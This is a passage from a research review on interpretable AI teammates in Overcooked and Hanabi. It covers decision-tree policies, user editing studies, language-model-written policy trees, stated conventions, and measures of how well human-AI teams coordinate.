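Suppose a node gives weight to only two features: 3 to "the agent is holding an onion" and 0.5 to "a soup is ready". Let b and α both be 1. If the agent is holding an onion and no soup is ready, y is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88, so 88% of the decision goes down the "yes" branch and 12% down the "no" branch. Changing the onion weight slightly also changes these shares slightly, which makes it possible to tell during training whether the change helped.

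It would be hard for a person to follow 13 weighted features through several nodes, so the researchers simplify each node in two ways. The node keeps only its most important feature, here whether the agent is holding an onion, and it gives a yes or no instead of a share. To keep the tree trainable, they use the straight-through trick, in which the agent acts on the yes or no but training calculates its adjustments as if the node had still given a share.

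Each leaf of the tree gives every named action a probability, and the agent picks an action at random according to those probabilities. Training penalises leaves that spread their probability over many actions, since these make the agent harder to predict. Leaves that always chose the same action would be even easier to read, but agents with such leaves did not learn to play as well.

The tree below is an illustration with invented probabilities. "Serve the soup" includes fetching a dish and filling it.

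```
Is the agent holding an onion?
  yes: put the onion in the pot 0.8, put the onion on a counter 0.2
  no:  Is a soup ready?
         yes: serve the soup 0.9, get an onion 0.1
         no:  get an onion 1.0
```

A partner who knows this tree and sees the agent holding an onion can expect it to go to the pot, but will be wrong one time in five.

### Pruning the tree

Small trees are easy to read but hard to train. The researchers tried sizes from 8 to 256 leaves and found that larger trees learned to play better. So they trained a tree with 256 leaves, which is eight questions deep, and then removed every part the agent could never reach.

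The pruning program works down the tree from the top and keeps track of the values each feature can still have. In the example, the agent reaches "Is a soup ready?" only when it isn't holding an onion. If the onion question came up again below that point, the answer could only be no, so the program would delete the question and its "yes" branch. It would also delete a question that always has the same answer, such as whether a feature that is always 0 or 1 exceeds 1.4. The deleted parts could not affect the agent's actions, so the pruned tree behaves exactly like the original.

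After pruning, the trees for the study's two kitchens had two and three leaves. One agent's whole strategy was a single yes-or-no question, with a set of probabilities for each answer. A person could memorise this strategy in under a minute, but it is crude. The 256-leaf tree was just as crude, because almost all of its questions had no effect after training.

### Fifty people in two kitchens

The researchers wanted people to be able to edit their partner because trained agents can be rigid. In one example, a person played Coordination Ring with one of the agents that Carroll and colleagues released. When the player passed ingredients over the middle counter, the agent froze for about 80% of the remaining game and the team scored nothing. When the player instead carried ingredients round the ring, as the agent did, the team scored 40.

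Their study used Forced Coordination and a new kitchen called Optional Collaboration, which has both onions and tomatoes. In the new kitchen, each player can cook alone, or the two can pass ingredients over a central counter to make mixed soups. A mixed soup earns 50 points and a soup with one ingredient earns 30. In Forced Coordination, every soup earns 60. Players also get small bonuses for intermediate steps, so the scores are not comparable with those in other studies.

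Ten people were in each of five groups.

| Group | Partner | Between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | Tree | The person edits the tree and sees the result |
| Retraining | Tree | The agent trains for five minutes, using the person's recent play, and the person sees the tree |
| Visible tree | Fixed tree | The person sees the tree |
| Hidden tree | The same fixed tree | The person sees nothing |
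| Network | Fixed FCP agent | The person sees nothing |

The editor let people add or remove questions, choose different features, and change the actions and probabilities at the leaves. A tree could grow to 16 leaves, and people had no time limit. In the retraining group, the agent kept its new policy only if that policy did better than the old one with a simulated player.

Everyone played four rounds in each kitchen, and the researchers asked them to aim for the highest score in the last round. The main analysis used each person's best score over the four rounds.

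In Forced Coordination, people who played with the network scored significantly higher than each of the four groups who played with a tree. Because all the groups were the same size, the reported p-values also imply a ranking of those four, with the editing group lowest and the hidden-tree group highest. The differences among the four were not significant, however, and several people in the editing group beat the network group's best score in their third or fourth round. Editing seems to have helped some people a lot and set others back.

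In Optional Collaboration, the network group again scored significantly higher than the retraining, visible-tree and hidden-tree groups. This time the editing group also scored significantly higher than those three, and it did not differ significantly from the network group. Only the editing and retraining groups improved significantly from the first round to the last. The evidence for editing is weaker in the last round, when the editing group scored significantly higher than only the visible-tree group.

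In Forced Coordination, the editing group's scores fell after the first round and then began to rise. The researchers relate this to a theory of human teams, in which performance often drops while members work out their roles. A simpler explanation is that people's edits damaged a tree that already worked well. The original tree had averaged 315 points with its training partner in this kitchen but only 171 in Optional Collaboration, so people risked less by changing it there.

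### What people gained from seeing the tree

The visible-tree and hidden-tree groups played with the same agent, so comparing them is the cleanest test of whether reading a policy helps. Their scores did not differ significantly in either kitchen. In the Minecraft experiments, experts may have built more slowly because the explanations distracted them. Distraction can't explain the lack of a significant difference here, since people saw the tree only between rounds.

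One possible reason is that people had little to learn from the tree. They could probably work out an agent with two or three leaves by watching it for four rounds. Much of the remaining uncertainty came from the random draw at each leaf, which no one could predict from the tree. The groups were also so small that the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

People's opinions of the agent may have changed more than the scores. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Human-Robot Collaboration* (Paleja, 2023), an earlier account of the same study, reports that in Optional Collaboration people viewed the agent more positively when they could see its tree. The 2024 paper does not include this result, so it is less secure than the others. It does match the Minecraft study, where people also thought better of an agent when they could see its tree but did not work faster.

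Paleja also analysed the words people chose to describe their partner. The most common words from people who saw a tree were "helpful" and "predictable" in Forced Coordination, and "unintelligent" in Optional Collaboration. In Forced Coordination, 41% of the editing group's words were negative, compared with 6% in the visible-tree group. In Optional Collaboration, 49% of the editing group's words were negative, even though the same people rated the agent more positively on a questionnaire than the hidden-tree group did. Perhaps people who try to improve an agent notice more of its faults.

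In Optional Collaboration, participants who knew decision trees well improved more over the four rounds. Most participants were engineering students, so the general public might find the editor harder to use. Even this group gave it an average usability score of 58, with some scores above 75 and others below 35.

Both groups could read the tree, so the editing group's advantage over the visible-tree group must come from editing. People may have made the agent a better cook, or they may have coordinated better with it because they had chosen its rules. A future study could separate these explanations by having a second person play with each edited agent without seeing its tree. If the second person scored as high as the first, the improvement would come from the agent's better cooking.

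### The 306 and 408 benchmarks

To see how good these scores were, the researchers wrote two simple rules for Optional Collaboration and had a pair of programs follow each one. Under the first rule, each program cooked alone and made single-ingredient soups, and the pair scored 306. Under the second, the programs took extra time to pass ingredients to each other, made mixed soups and scored 408.

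Each soup also earns bonuses of 3 points for every ingredient, 3 for the dish and 5 for picking the soup up. A mixed soup with three ingredients is therefore worth about 67 points, and a plain one about 47. By this estimate, both pairs made roughly six soups, so sharing increased the value of each soup but not the number made.

All five groups scored well below 408. The FCP network had averaged 295 with its training partner, close to the score for working alone, and people who played with it could not score far above 306. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* treats this as a critical negative result for learned agents in general. The network outscored the tree largely by cooking competently while ignoring its partner. The researchers suspect it learned this from its untrained practice partners, since an agent can do little with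 them except work alone.

The benchmark is demanding, however, because both programs followed the same plan from the first timestep and never had to guess what the other would do. No one played with the hand-written sharing rule as a partner, and no two people played together, so it isn't clear how close to 408 a team with a person in it could get. The shortfall is partly due to the agents' flaws and partly due to the difficulty of working with an unfamiliar partner.

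### Is the tree to blame, or its training?

The network may have beaten the tree because readable trees are too simple to play well. Several findings count against this.

The tree had room for 256 leaves but ended up using two or three. A richer policy was available, and training didn't find it. If readability had been the constraint, training should have filled the large tree, and the difficulty would have been in shrinking it. Some people then beat the network group's best score in Forced Coordination with trees of at most 16 leaves.

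The hand-written rules are further evidence. They consist of conditions and named actions that a person can read, and even the rule for working alone scored slightly more than the trained network. The tree scored only 171 in the same kitchen, even with its training partner. Agents usually score very well with a familiar partner, so this suggests that the tree had not learned the task properly.

The comparison with the network is also flawed because the tree learned with a single partner, while the network trained with a population of 96. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found that an end-to-end learner gained about 30 points from a similar change of partners, so the network would probably have done better with unfamiliar partners even if the two agents had been equally skilled. A fairer test would train both with the same 96 partners.

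The researchers also conclude that the training methods for readable agents need to improve. This is still a problem for anyone who wants to use such a tree today, but better methods could solve it, whereas a limit on what trees can express would be permanent.

### A tree written by a language model

Another way to avoid the training problem is to have a language model write the tree. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) do this with Co-π-tree, a method they present in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*. Their agent has two trees. The first predicts what the partner will do next, and the second uses that prediction to pick one of six named actions: pick up an onion, put it in a pot, pick up a dish, fill it with soup, deliver the soup, or put something on a counter.

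The language model is GPT-4o, and its instructions contain the rules of the game, the six actions and a few worked examples. The method repeats the following loop ten times:

1. The model writes both trees in plain text.
2. The model turns the text into a short Python program.
3. The program plays the game with one artificial partner. Separate hand-written code handles walking and pressing "interact". It also keeps a log of each scene, whether the chosen action was possible and whether the prediction about the partner was right.
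4. If the score at least equals the best so far, the new trees replace the old ones. Otherwise the old trees stay.
5. The model reads the log, names the one branch that wasted the most time and proposes a repair to that branch alone. The repair and summaries of earlier successful trees go into the instructions for the next attempt.

If several attempts in a row fail to improve the score, the method makes the model's writing more random. The setting for randomness starts at 0.4 and follows

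min(1.2, 0.4 × (1 + log(1 + u)))

where u is the number of attempts since the last improvement. After three failures it is about 0.95.

Co-π-tree does not use the language model once the trees are finished. Other agents query a language model throughout the game, which is slow. Co-π-tree needed 77.7% fewer queries than the average of two such agents, ProAgent and CausalPlan, and took 97.1% less time per decision.

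Zhang and colleagues print one pair of trees before and after revision. They come from Cramped Room, where the score rose from 160 to 187. In the revised version, an agent with empty hands does the following:

```
If a pot still needs onions: pick up an onion
Otherwise, if a soup is ready:
    if the partner is fetching or filling a dish: pick up an onion
    otherwise: pick up a dish
Otherwise: pick up an onion
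```

If the partner is about to serve the soup, the agent starts on the next one. This rule is easy to follow and divides the labour sensibly.

The rest of the tree has some problems. Under one repair, an agent holding a dish should pick up an onion if all the pots are idle, which is impossible because players can carry only one thing at a time. The model's instructions gave this mistake as an example of what to avoid. Another repair covers the case where a soup is ready and a pot still needs onions, but Cramped Room has only one pot, so the two can't be true at once. The last nine rules repeat cases that the first four already cover, and some contradict the rules above them. If the program checks the rules in order, these nine never apply.

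The agent scored well despite these faults, and the program may catch the impossible action before it does any harm. An outsider can find the faults with a few minutes' reading, which would be hopeless with a neural network. But a player who took the nine dead rules seriously would predict the wrong actions. The pruning used for the control tree could remove rules like these.

### Scores with artificial partners

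Zhang and colleagues tested Co-π-tree on the five standard layouts with six kinds of artificial partner. No tree was tested with the partner that had helped to refine it. The agent played each layout from both starting positions and came first in eight of the ten settings. The table gives averages over the two positions for Co-π-tree and three of the eight baselines.

| Layout | Co-π-tree | CausalPlan | COLE | FCP |
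|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 181 | 172 | 154 | 173 |
| Coordination Ring | 164 | 154 | 147 | 137 |
| Counter Circuit | 117 | 107 | 86 | 40 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 257 | 240 | 169 | 156 |
| Forced Coordination | 49 | 49 | 41 | 38 |
| Average | 154 | 144 | 119 | 109 |

Co-π-tree's headline gain of 35.4% is relative to the average of all eight baselines, some of which are weak. Its lead is about 6% over CausalPlan, the strongest baseline, and about 29% over COLE, the strongest that doesn't use a language model.

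The trees had most of their advantage over the neural networks before any revision. They averaged 142 points at that stage, well above COLE and about level with the two agents that query a language model during play. The revision loop then added about 8%. GPT-4o's first attempt may have been good because it had the rules, the named actions and the worked examples, and because people had already written the code for walking. COLE and FCP had to learn all of this by playing.

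Both exceptions were in Forced Coordination. Co-π-tree came second from one position, with 63 points to CausalPlan's 64. From the other position it scored 36, while the best baseline, an older population-trained agent, scored 61. Revision didn't help on this layout either. Zhang and colleagues explain that each tree adapts to the habits of the one partner it practised with, such as when that partner leaves an onion on the counter. A new partner may do this at a different time, and neither cook can serve a soup without the other.

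### Did anyone have to understand the tree?

Twenty volunteers from a local university also played with Co-π-tree. They were 18 to 30 years old, and nearly all were new to Overcooked. After at least five practice rounds, they played two games with each agent, one from each position.

The written results cover three agents: the full Co-π-tree, a version whose action tree doesn't use the prediction about the partner, and a version with no prediction at all. The full agent had the highest average on all five layouts, and the version without prediction had the lowest. The first two had been about equal with artificial partners, so predicting the partner seems to help more when the partner is a person. Since all three agents are readable trees, this comparison can't show whether people do better with a readable agent than with a neural network. Zhang and colleagues left ProAgent out because its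 pauses were too long for live play.

The tests with people recorded only scores. Players did not see the tree, answer questions about it or predict what the agent would do. The evidence that people can understand Co-π-tree consists of the printed example and the general argument that people can follow explicit rules. The agent succeeded with people because of its predictions about them, and it would have done equally well with an unreadable tree.

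The study of the control tree came closer, since three of its five groups saw the tree and everyone rated the teamwork afterwards. But it did not test whether people could use the tree to predict the agent's next action. The best evidence for that is still the Minecraft experiment, in which people who saw a tree were better at answering questions about what the agent would do next. Paleja also reports that people found a related kind of tree easier to follow and quicker to check than a neural network, though that tree modelled human decisions and did not control a teammate.

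### Does readability cost points?

Like the control tree, Co-π-tree is a tree of named conditions and actions. With artificial partners, it beat every neural network it was compared with on four of the five standard layouts. The control tree therefore seems to score lower than a neural network because of the way it was produced, rather than because it is readable.

Both trees depend on features, named actions and path-finding code that people wrote for this game, and Co-π-tree also needed a language model that could interpret the rules. The neural networks did not need most of this. Some of the loss in score has been replaced by work for the people who prepare the task, and that work would grow if the task were harder to put into words. A more complicated task would probably also need a larger tree. Paleja warns that large trees take time to understand and may be the wrong way to communicate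 during play, and suggests turning them into descriptions in ordinary language.

Neither study shows that readability raised a team's score. Showing people the control tree made no measurable difference, and no one saw Co-π-tree's rules. Letting people change the rules did help in one kitchen, and that may be the stronger practical argument for readable policies. A player whose partner is a rigid neural network can only adapt to it. One participant in the control-tree study said, "I'll do what it wants me to do."

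## Strategies stated in words and conventions in Hanabi

A cook who doesn't know an agent's rules can still watch where it walks, but Hanabi players have no movements to watch and rely on hints about their own hidden cards. Anything a hint means beyond a colour or a rank depends on the team's convention, so a named strategy in Hanabi is a code for reading hints throughout the game. Bard and colleagues point out that under a convention even a missing hint is informative, because it means that no situation calling for one has come up.

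### One hand, two codes

Experienced players often give colour hints and rank hints different meanings. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (Hu and Sadigh, 2023) describes two such conventions. In the colour code, a colour hint means "play this card" and a rank hint means "keep this card". The rank code swaps the two meanings.

Suppose Ana sees that Ben holds a red 2, a blue 3, a yellow 4, a white 4 and a green 1. The red stack has reached 1, the green stack has reached 2, and the other three are empty. One blue 3 has been discarded, so Ben has the last one. Ana wants him to play the red 2 and keep the blue 3.

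| What Ana wants | Her hint in the colour code | Her hint in the rank code |
|---|---|---|
| Ben plays the red 2 | "Red" | "Two" |
| Ben keeps the blue 3 | "Three" | "Blue" |

Either code works if both players use it. But suppose Ana uses the colour code and Ben the rank code. Ana says "red", and Ben keeps a card he should have played. Ana says "three", and Ben plays the blue 3, hoping it is the green 3. The team loses one of its three lives. It also loses the last blue 3, so it can never play the blue 4 or 5 either, and its highest possible score falls from 25 to 22. Ben followed his own code correctly, and he could not tell from the hints that Ana was using another.

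Researchers can look for such clashes by pairing every agent with every other and recording the scores in a grid. *ConventionPlay* (2026) uses such a grid to identify conventions, because agents score well together when their conventions are compatible and badly when they aren't. An adaptable agent can belong to more than one group of compatible agents. Clashes can lower scores sharply. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) lists a learned agent called SAD that averages 24 points with a copy of itself and 3 with agents it never trained with.

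### Training an agent to follow a sentence

People avoid Ben's problem by agreeing on a code before the game. Many conventions fit in a sentence. *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019) gives the example of a rule that players discard unidentified cards from oldest to newest. Learned agents usually come with no such stated rule. Bard and colleagues note that the learned agents they examined do not encode conventions explicitly, and that "convention" is just a convenient description of the agents' behavior.

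Hu and Sadigh start with a strategy stated in words and train the agent to follow it. They first tried this in a small game with five balls, some of which add a point and some of which subtract one. Alice can see which are which and says a number from 1 to 5. Bob, who is blindfolded, picks up a ball or quits. Ordinary training can settle on any mapping from numbers to balls, and a strange mapping scores as well as an obvious one. When Hu and Sadigh instructed Bob to select the same number as his partner, all ten training runs produced the obvious mapping.

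In Hanabi, the method has four steps:

1. A person writes an instruction. For the colour code, it tells the agent to play any cards whose colour its partner has pointed out, and otherwise to consider giving a colour hint.
2. A program describes the partner's last action in words and asks the language model GPT-3.5 whether, given the instruction, the agent should make a particular move. It repeats the question for every combination of last action and move. A "yes" gives the move a mark of 1, and a "no" gives it 0.
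3. A formula turns the marks into a prior, which is a probability for each legal move before the agent has considered the state of the game. If s_a is the mark for move a, the prior is p(a) = exp(β s_a) ÷ Σ_b exp(β s_b), where the sum covers all legal moves.
4. The agent trains by Q-learning, in which it estimates Q(τ, a), the future reward it can expect from move a after everything it has observed and done so far, τ. It then picks the move with the highest value of

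Q(τ, a) + λ log p(a)

The weight λ sets how much the instruction counts. Hu and Sadigh set β to 1, so the logarithm for a "yes" move is 1 higher than for a "no" move. At first λ is 0.15, which gives every "yes" move a bonus of 0.15 over a "no" move, on a scale where a successfully played card is worth 1. If the agent expects 0.3 more from a "no" move than from a "yes" move, it still picks the "no" move. The bonus halves at regular intervals and is below 0.01 in the last fifth of training.

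The instruction therefore matters most when two moves look about equally good, such as when a team could adopt either code. Once both players favour the colour code, colour hints start to work, and the agent has a reason to keep using them after the head start has almost gone.

When playing with copies of themselves, the agents averaged 23.8 points with the colour code and 23.9 with the rank code, almost matching the 24.0 from the same training without an instruction. They also relied much more on the kind of hint named in their instruction. The language model didn't have to be good at Hanabi, since it never received the rules or the cards on the table. A simpler instruction led it to answer about 3% of the questions wrongly, but the resulting agents were nearly identical.

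### The benefit of knowing the instruction

Ten people then played with three agents each, in random order. One was the agent trained without an instruction. Another followed one of the two codes, but the person didn't see its instruction. The third followed the other code, and the person read its instruction before playing. A team that loses all three lives scores zero, so the published figures are enough to calculate the average score for the remaining games.

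| Partner | Average score | Games lost | Average in the other games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction in training | 9.8 | 5 of 10 | 19.6 |
| Instruction hidden from the person | 7.8 | 6 of 10 | 19.5 |
| Instruction shown to the person | 18.7 | 1 of 10 | 20.8 |

People scored significantly higher when they knew the instruction. Almost all of the gain came from fewer teams losing all their lives, as Ben's did, since teams that kept at least one life scored about the same with every partner. People also found the agents easier to understand, more predictable and more trustworthy when they had read the instruction.

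When people didn't know the instruction, the agents that followed a human code did no better than the agent that had none. Apparently, a strategy that could be put into words helped only if someone told the partner what it was. This result is much more favourable to announcements than Fernandes and Sardinha's kitchen experiment, in which messages about HA2's subtasks did not raise scores. One likely reason is that the Hanabi players read a single sentence before the game, and it stayed true throughout.

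The test was very small, however, and the sentence may have helped because it describes a sensible way to play Hanabi, which might help a beginner with any reasonable partner. Hu and Sadigh could check this by giving some people the colour instruction before a game with the rank agent. If the benefit comes from knowing the partner's code, these people should do worse than people who get no instruction.

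### Conventions as moves, rewards and programs

*Augmenting the action space with conventions to improve multi-agent cooperation in Hanabi* (2024) proposes adding conventions to the list of moves an agent chooses from. For example, the list might include "play the card my partner has just singled out" alongside "play my third card". The proposal is partly a response to earlier research, which relied on complex methods that took a lot of computation to train.

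A convention on the list of moves resembles one of HA2's subtasks, because a person can name what the agent has chosen. But HA2 can put an onion in the pot whatever its partner is thinking, while playing a singled-out card in Hanabi is a good move only if the partner singled it out to be played. A list of named conventions therefore doesn't by itself solve the problem of coordinating with an unfamiliar partner.

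Another approach is to reward an agent for following a convention. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did this with "5 Save", a human convention for protecting a teammate's 5 from being discarded. They gave the extra reward to only one player and added a small network that gave this player a measure of how well it was following the convention. The agents learned the convention and still played well. With the reward alone, they also learned the convention but played less well. When the researchers applied the method to every player, the agents often failed to learn the convention. All the players were programs, so the results don't show whether a person would find the trained agent easier to play with.

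Language models can now write complete programs that play Hanabi, much as GPT-4o wrote the kitchen agent's trees. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), coding agents receive the first level of the H-Group conventions, a system that a community of Hanabi players publishes and teaches. Each agent writes a program to play with programs that other coding agents have written independently. The agents are told to assume that a hint means the same to everyone, but to expect partners to differ in matters such as how much risk they take. Each program is judged by its scores with these other programs, and a high score with a copy of itself only checks that it can play.

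### Twelve factors that people can name

Cyclone combines a fixed, hand-written list of twelve factors with a learned weight for each one. Intermediate players helped to draw up the list, which covers what people consider when choosing a move, such as whether it plays a playable card, discards a card that the team can spare, or gives a hint that singles out a playable card. Kantack (2021) describes the agent in *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* and built it for a contest at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory to find the best Hanabi partner for people.

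To value a move, Cyclone estimates how likely the move is to bring about each factor, multiplies that probability by the factor's weight and adds up the results:

value of a move = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + h₁₂w₁₂

Here h is the probability and w the weight, except that for one factor h is the number of hint tokens left. In Kantack's example, only two factors matter. Playing a playable card has a weight of 1, and discarding a spare card has a weight of 0.1. If a card is certainly spare and has a 50% chance of being playable, discarding it is worth 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 and playing it is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so Cyclone plays it. With other weights, Cyclone might discard it.

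Kantack trained three versions. The first imitates 376 of his own decisions and matches 64% of them. The second learned weights that score well when it plays with a copy of itself. The third learned to play with the first, so it trained with a model of a person, as a BCP agent does. Kantack entered the third version in the contest, and it won with an average of 16.5 points alongside 21 people it had never played with, about 4 points more than a well-known learned agent in the same contest.

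The table compares it with three other agents, using scores that Siu and colleagues collected from earlier studies. Different people played with each agent and the conditions varied, so small differences in score mean little.

| Agent | How it decides | With a copy of itself | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclone | Learned weights on named factors | 20.1 | 16.5 |
| Other-Play | Learned network | 24.1 | 15.8 |
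| SAD with an extra training task | Learned network | 24.0 | 9.2 |
| Intentional AI | Hand-written rules | 12.6 | 15.0 |

Cyclone scores well below the two networks when each agent plays with a copy of itself. When the partner is a person instead, Cyclone's score drops by less than four points, while the networks' scores drop by about eight and fifteen points.

An engineer can get some idea of how Cyclone adapted by reading twelve weights. In the version that imitates Kantack, hints that single out an unplayable card have a weight of 0, so they carry no penalty. The contest version gives such hints a weight of −5. It also puts half as much weight on playing a card that its partner has singled out. In effect, it follows the convention strictly in its own hints but relies less on a human partner doing the same.

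It is less clear that practice with a model of a person made the difference. Kantack, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Instructive artificial intelligence (AI) for human training, assistance, and explainability*, report that the contest version and the version trained with its own copy scored the same on average in early games with people. Only two very experienced players took part, so this is weak evidence, but the choice of factors may have mattered more than the final weights.

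People may also find the weights hard to use. Kantack and colleagues first set them to match what players believed they were doing, then had to change them considerably to predict what a person actually did. A player who misjudges their own priorities won't learn much from hearing that the agent values a spare discard at 0.8. Kantack and colleagues suggest comparing the two sets of weights and telling the person what to value more or less. People in the contest had no such help and knew the agents only by neutral names, so Cyclone's score doesn't show that they understood it.

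### A partner that people preferred without scoring more

Siu and colleagues compared SmartBot, an agent built entirely from hand-written rules, with Other-Play, a learned agent. SmartBot uses conventions that are common among people, and Other-Play's training discourages arbitrary codes that a stranger could not guess. Unlike Cyclone and HA2, neither agent learns to choose among named rules, so the study doesn't show how people would respond to an agent that does.

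Twenty-nine people played three games with each agent without knowing which was which. Their scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (p = .709). But when they compared the agents at the end, they preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and felt better understood by it. They also considered it the better and more reliable player. Only their answers about mental effort showed no clear preference.

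Some people preferred SmartBot even though they had scored far more with Other-Play. One scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, but still gave SmartBot the strongest preference the scale allowed. Another complained about Other-Play, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

Most of the dislike for Other-Play came from the 19 participants who considered themselves experienced. They rated it much lower than the ten novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Experienced players expect a partner to share their conventions, so Other-Play can violate more of their expectations than a novice's. Its training assumes a partner trained in a similar way, and some versions still develop private codes, such as using a colour hint to tell the partner to discard their fifth card.

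The study had only one agent of each kind, so it couldn't show whether people liked SmartBot because its rules were hand-written, because it used familiar conventions, or for some other reason.

### What predicts people's ratings

A larger study by the same group, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), suggests that people have no general dislike of learned agents. Its 241 participants each played with two of eight agents. Three of the agents were rule-based, including one that moved at random, and five were learned.

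Some of the highest ratings went to agents trained by off-belief learning. This method trains a series of agents, each reading more into its partner's moves than the one before. The first agent takes only the literal content of a hint. The second assumes that its partner plays like the first, the third assumes a partner like the second, and so on. None of these agents receives a named strategy.

SmartBot and Other-Play received similar teamwork ratings in the later study, although people had clearly preferred SmartBot in 2021. Differences in the participants' experience may explain the change. Most participants in 2021 were experienced players, and the novices rated the two agents about equally. The later study recruited from a general pool of research volunteers and university mailing lists, which probably contained more novices.

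The researchers also looked for measures that predict how people rate an agent's teamwork. The rating combined six questions, including whether people understood the agent's intentions and found it predictable. The correlations below leave out the random agent, which played so badly that including it distorts some of them.

| Measure | Correlation with teamwork rating |
|---|---|
| How closely one player's move is tied to the other's next move | 0.33 |
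| Variety of the agent's actions | 0.30 |
| Score with agents trained by the same method | 0.23 |
| Score with people | 0.20 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.17 |
| Score with unrelated agents | 0.05 (not significant) |
| How often the agent discards a card known to be playable | −0.20 |

The score with people was a weak predictor, and none of the measures was a strong one. The strongest fits the idea that people like a partner who responds to them. But most of these measures have only one value per agent, so the correlations are based on seven agents despite the hundreds of ratings. A single agent that people liked for another reason could easily shift the correlations.

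Players gave more direct evidence by pressing a button whenever a partner's move seemed questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the available information already showed that the card was unplayable. Agents rarely made such moves when they played with each other. Siu and colleagues conclude that designers should train agents to avoid moves that look irrational, even when those moves would help later. A person who sees one obvious blunder may stop believing that any of the agent's moves have a reason.

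### Measuring what a hint conveys

Ratings don't show whether a team is actually using a code. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measure this from game records. For each card a person plays, they calculate the probability that the play would fail if hints had only their literal meaning. They then compare the average of these probabilities with how often the plays really failed:

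convention gap = average predicted failure − actual failure rate

Ben's red card is an example. Suppose Ana holds no red cards and Ben has seen only one, a 1 on the table. That leaves nine red cards he can't see: two 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. Only a 2 is playable. If "red" told him only the card's colour, playing it would fail with probability 7 ÷ 9, or 78%. If he and Ana share the colour code, he plays it anyway and succeeds. A team that often succeeds with cards like this has a large gap.

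Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content, provided the shuffle is fair and the player uses only what they have seen in the game. But a positive gap doesn't prove that the players share a code, because a partner who simply tends to hint at playable cards will also produce one.

The researchers applied the measure to 425 games between people on the website hanab.live and to about 2,000 older games between people and three rule-based agents. Two of these agents, Intentional and Full, choose hints by working out what the person should do. The third, Outer, just gives informative hints.

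| The person's partner | Predicted failure | Actual failure | Convention gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 24.1 |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 20.2 |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 6.2 |

People took similar risks with all three agents but failed more than twice as often with Outer as with Full. The agent was drawn at random for each game, and the difference also appeared among people who had played with both agents, so it isn't simply because better players got better partners. People seem to benefit when an agent chooses its hints with a purpose, even when no one explains the purpose to them. They may have failed more often with Outer partly because its hints pointed to playable cards only 44% of the time, compared with 57% for Full and 59% for Intentional.

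In simulated games between seven rule-based agents, the gap was −0.6 points. Most of these agents seldom or never played a card unless it was certain to be safe, so hidden meanings were of little use to them.

### What people do that the learned agents don't

Agents trained by off-belief learning do develop conventions. The gap between their predicted and actual failure rates rose from 1.6 points at the first level to 21.7 at the fifth, while their plays failed less often. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) found that three quarters of the fifth level's gap came from cards the agent played immediately after a colour hint. These plays were predicted to fail 41% of the time but failed only 0.8% of the time. The agent had in effect learned the colour code, one of the two codes that Hu and Sadigh had to put into words for their agents.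 A learned convention can therefore be easy to name even if the training used no names.

Fukushima and Puphal tested how much the agents depended on this convention by forbidding them to play a card straight after a colour hint. The team's average score fell by 2.0 points, from 24.1 to 22.1. The agents often played the same cards a turn later, so the hint still conveyed its meaning. When the researchers forbade the agents to play such cards at any time, the score fell by 5.8 points.

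In most common situations, people and the higher-level agents had similar gaps. The largest difference was in what Fukushima and Puphal call indirect reference, where a player gives a hint about one card to get their partner to play another. Experienced players call one form of this a finesse. For example, suppose only 1s are on the table and a player learns from a hint that one of their cards is a 3. The 3 isn't playable yet, but the hint makes sense if the player's newest card is the missing 2. A player who knows the convention therefore plays that card, even though they've had no hint about it.

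In 2.6% of their plays, people played a card after a colour hint had pointed to a different one, with a gap of 61 points. The fifth-level agent did this in 0.3% of its plays, with a gap of 14 points. In the most striking cases, people played a card that no hint had touched. Based on the literal information alone, these plays had a 70% chance of failing, but only 6% failed. A second collection of games from the same website showed the same pattern.

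These people weren't simply better players, since the fifth-level agent averaged 24.2 points with a copy of itself and the human pairs averaged 18.5. But many players on this website have studied the H-Group conventions, a shared code that is written down and taught. The gap would probably be smaller for casual players, and the records don't show how much of it depends on the teaching.

Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to express a finesse, because an agent at each level interprets a hint only as an agent at the previous level would have used it. A written instruction might add the finesse, but Hu and Sadigh's method would need changes first, because their language model receives only the partner's last action. To recognise a finesse, it would also have to be given the cards on the table.

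## Where the performance cost comes from and how large it is

If agents trained by off-belief learning can't use finesses, they lose the points that finesses would have earned. A list of named strategies can also leave out good moves, so it seems that such a list can only lower the score.

Suppose the partner always behaves in the same way. Let F be the set of all policies an agent could follow, and let N be the smaller set open to an agent that picks from named strategies. If J(π, h) is the average score of a team made up of policy π and partner h, then

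max J(π, h) over π in N ≤ max J(π, h) over π in F

because every policy in N is also in F. An end-to-end learner with the same inputs and memory could at worst copy the best named agent move for move, and it might find something better. The gap between the two sides is the performance cost of the list with that partner.

The argument is valid, but it doesn't establish how large the cost is. If the best policy overall is in N, the cost is zero.

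It also compares the best policy in each set, but training rarely finds either one. HA2 outscored its end-to-end baselines by over 18% when paired with people. Those people never saw its subtasks and could respond only to its moves, so an end-to-end learner could in principle have made the same moves and got the same response, but the baselines had not learned to play as well.

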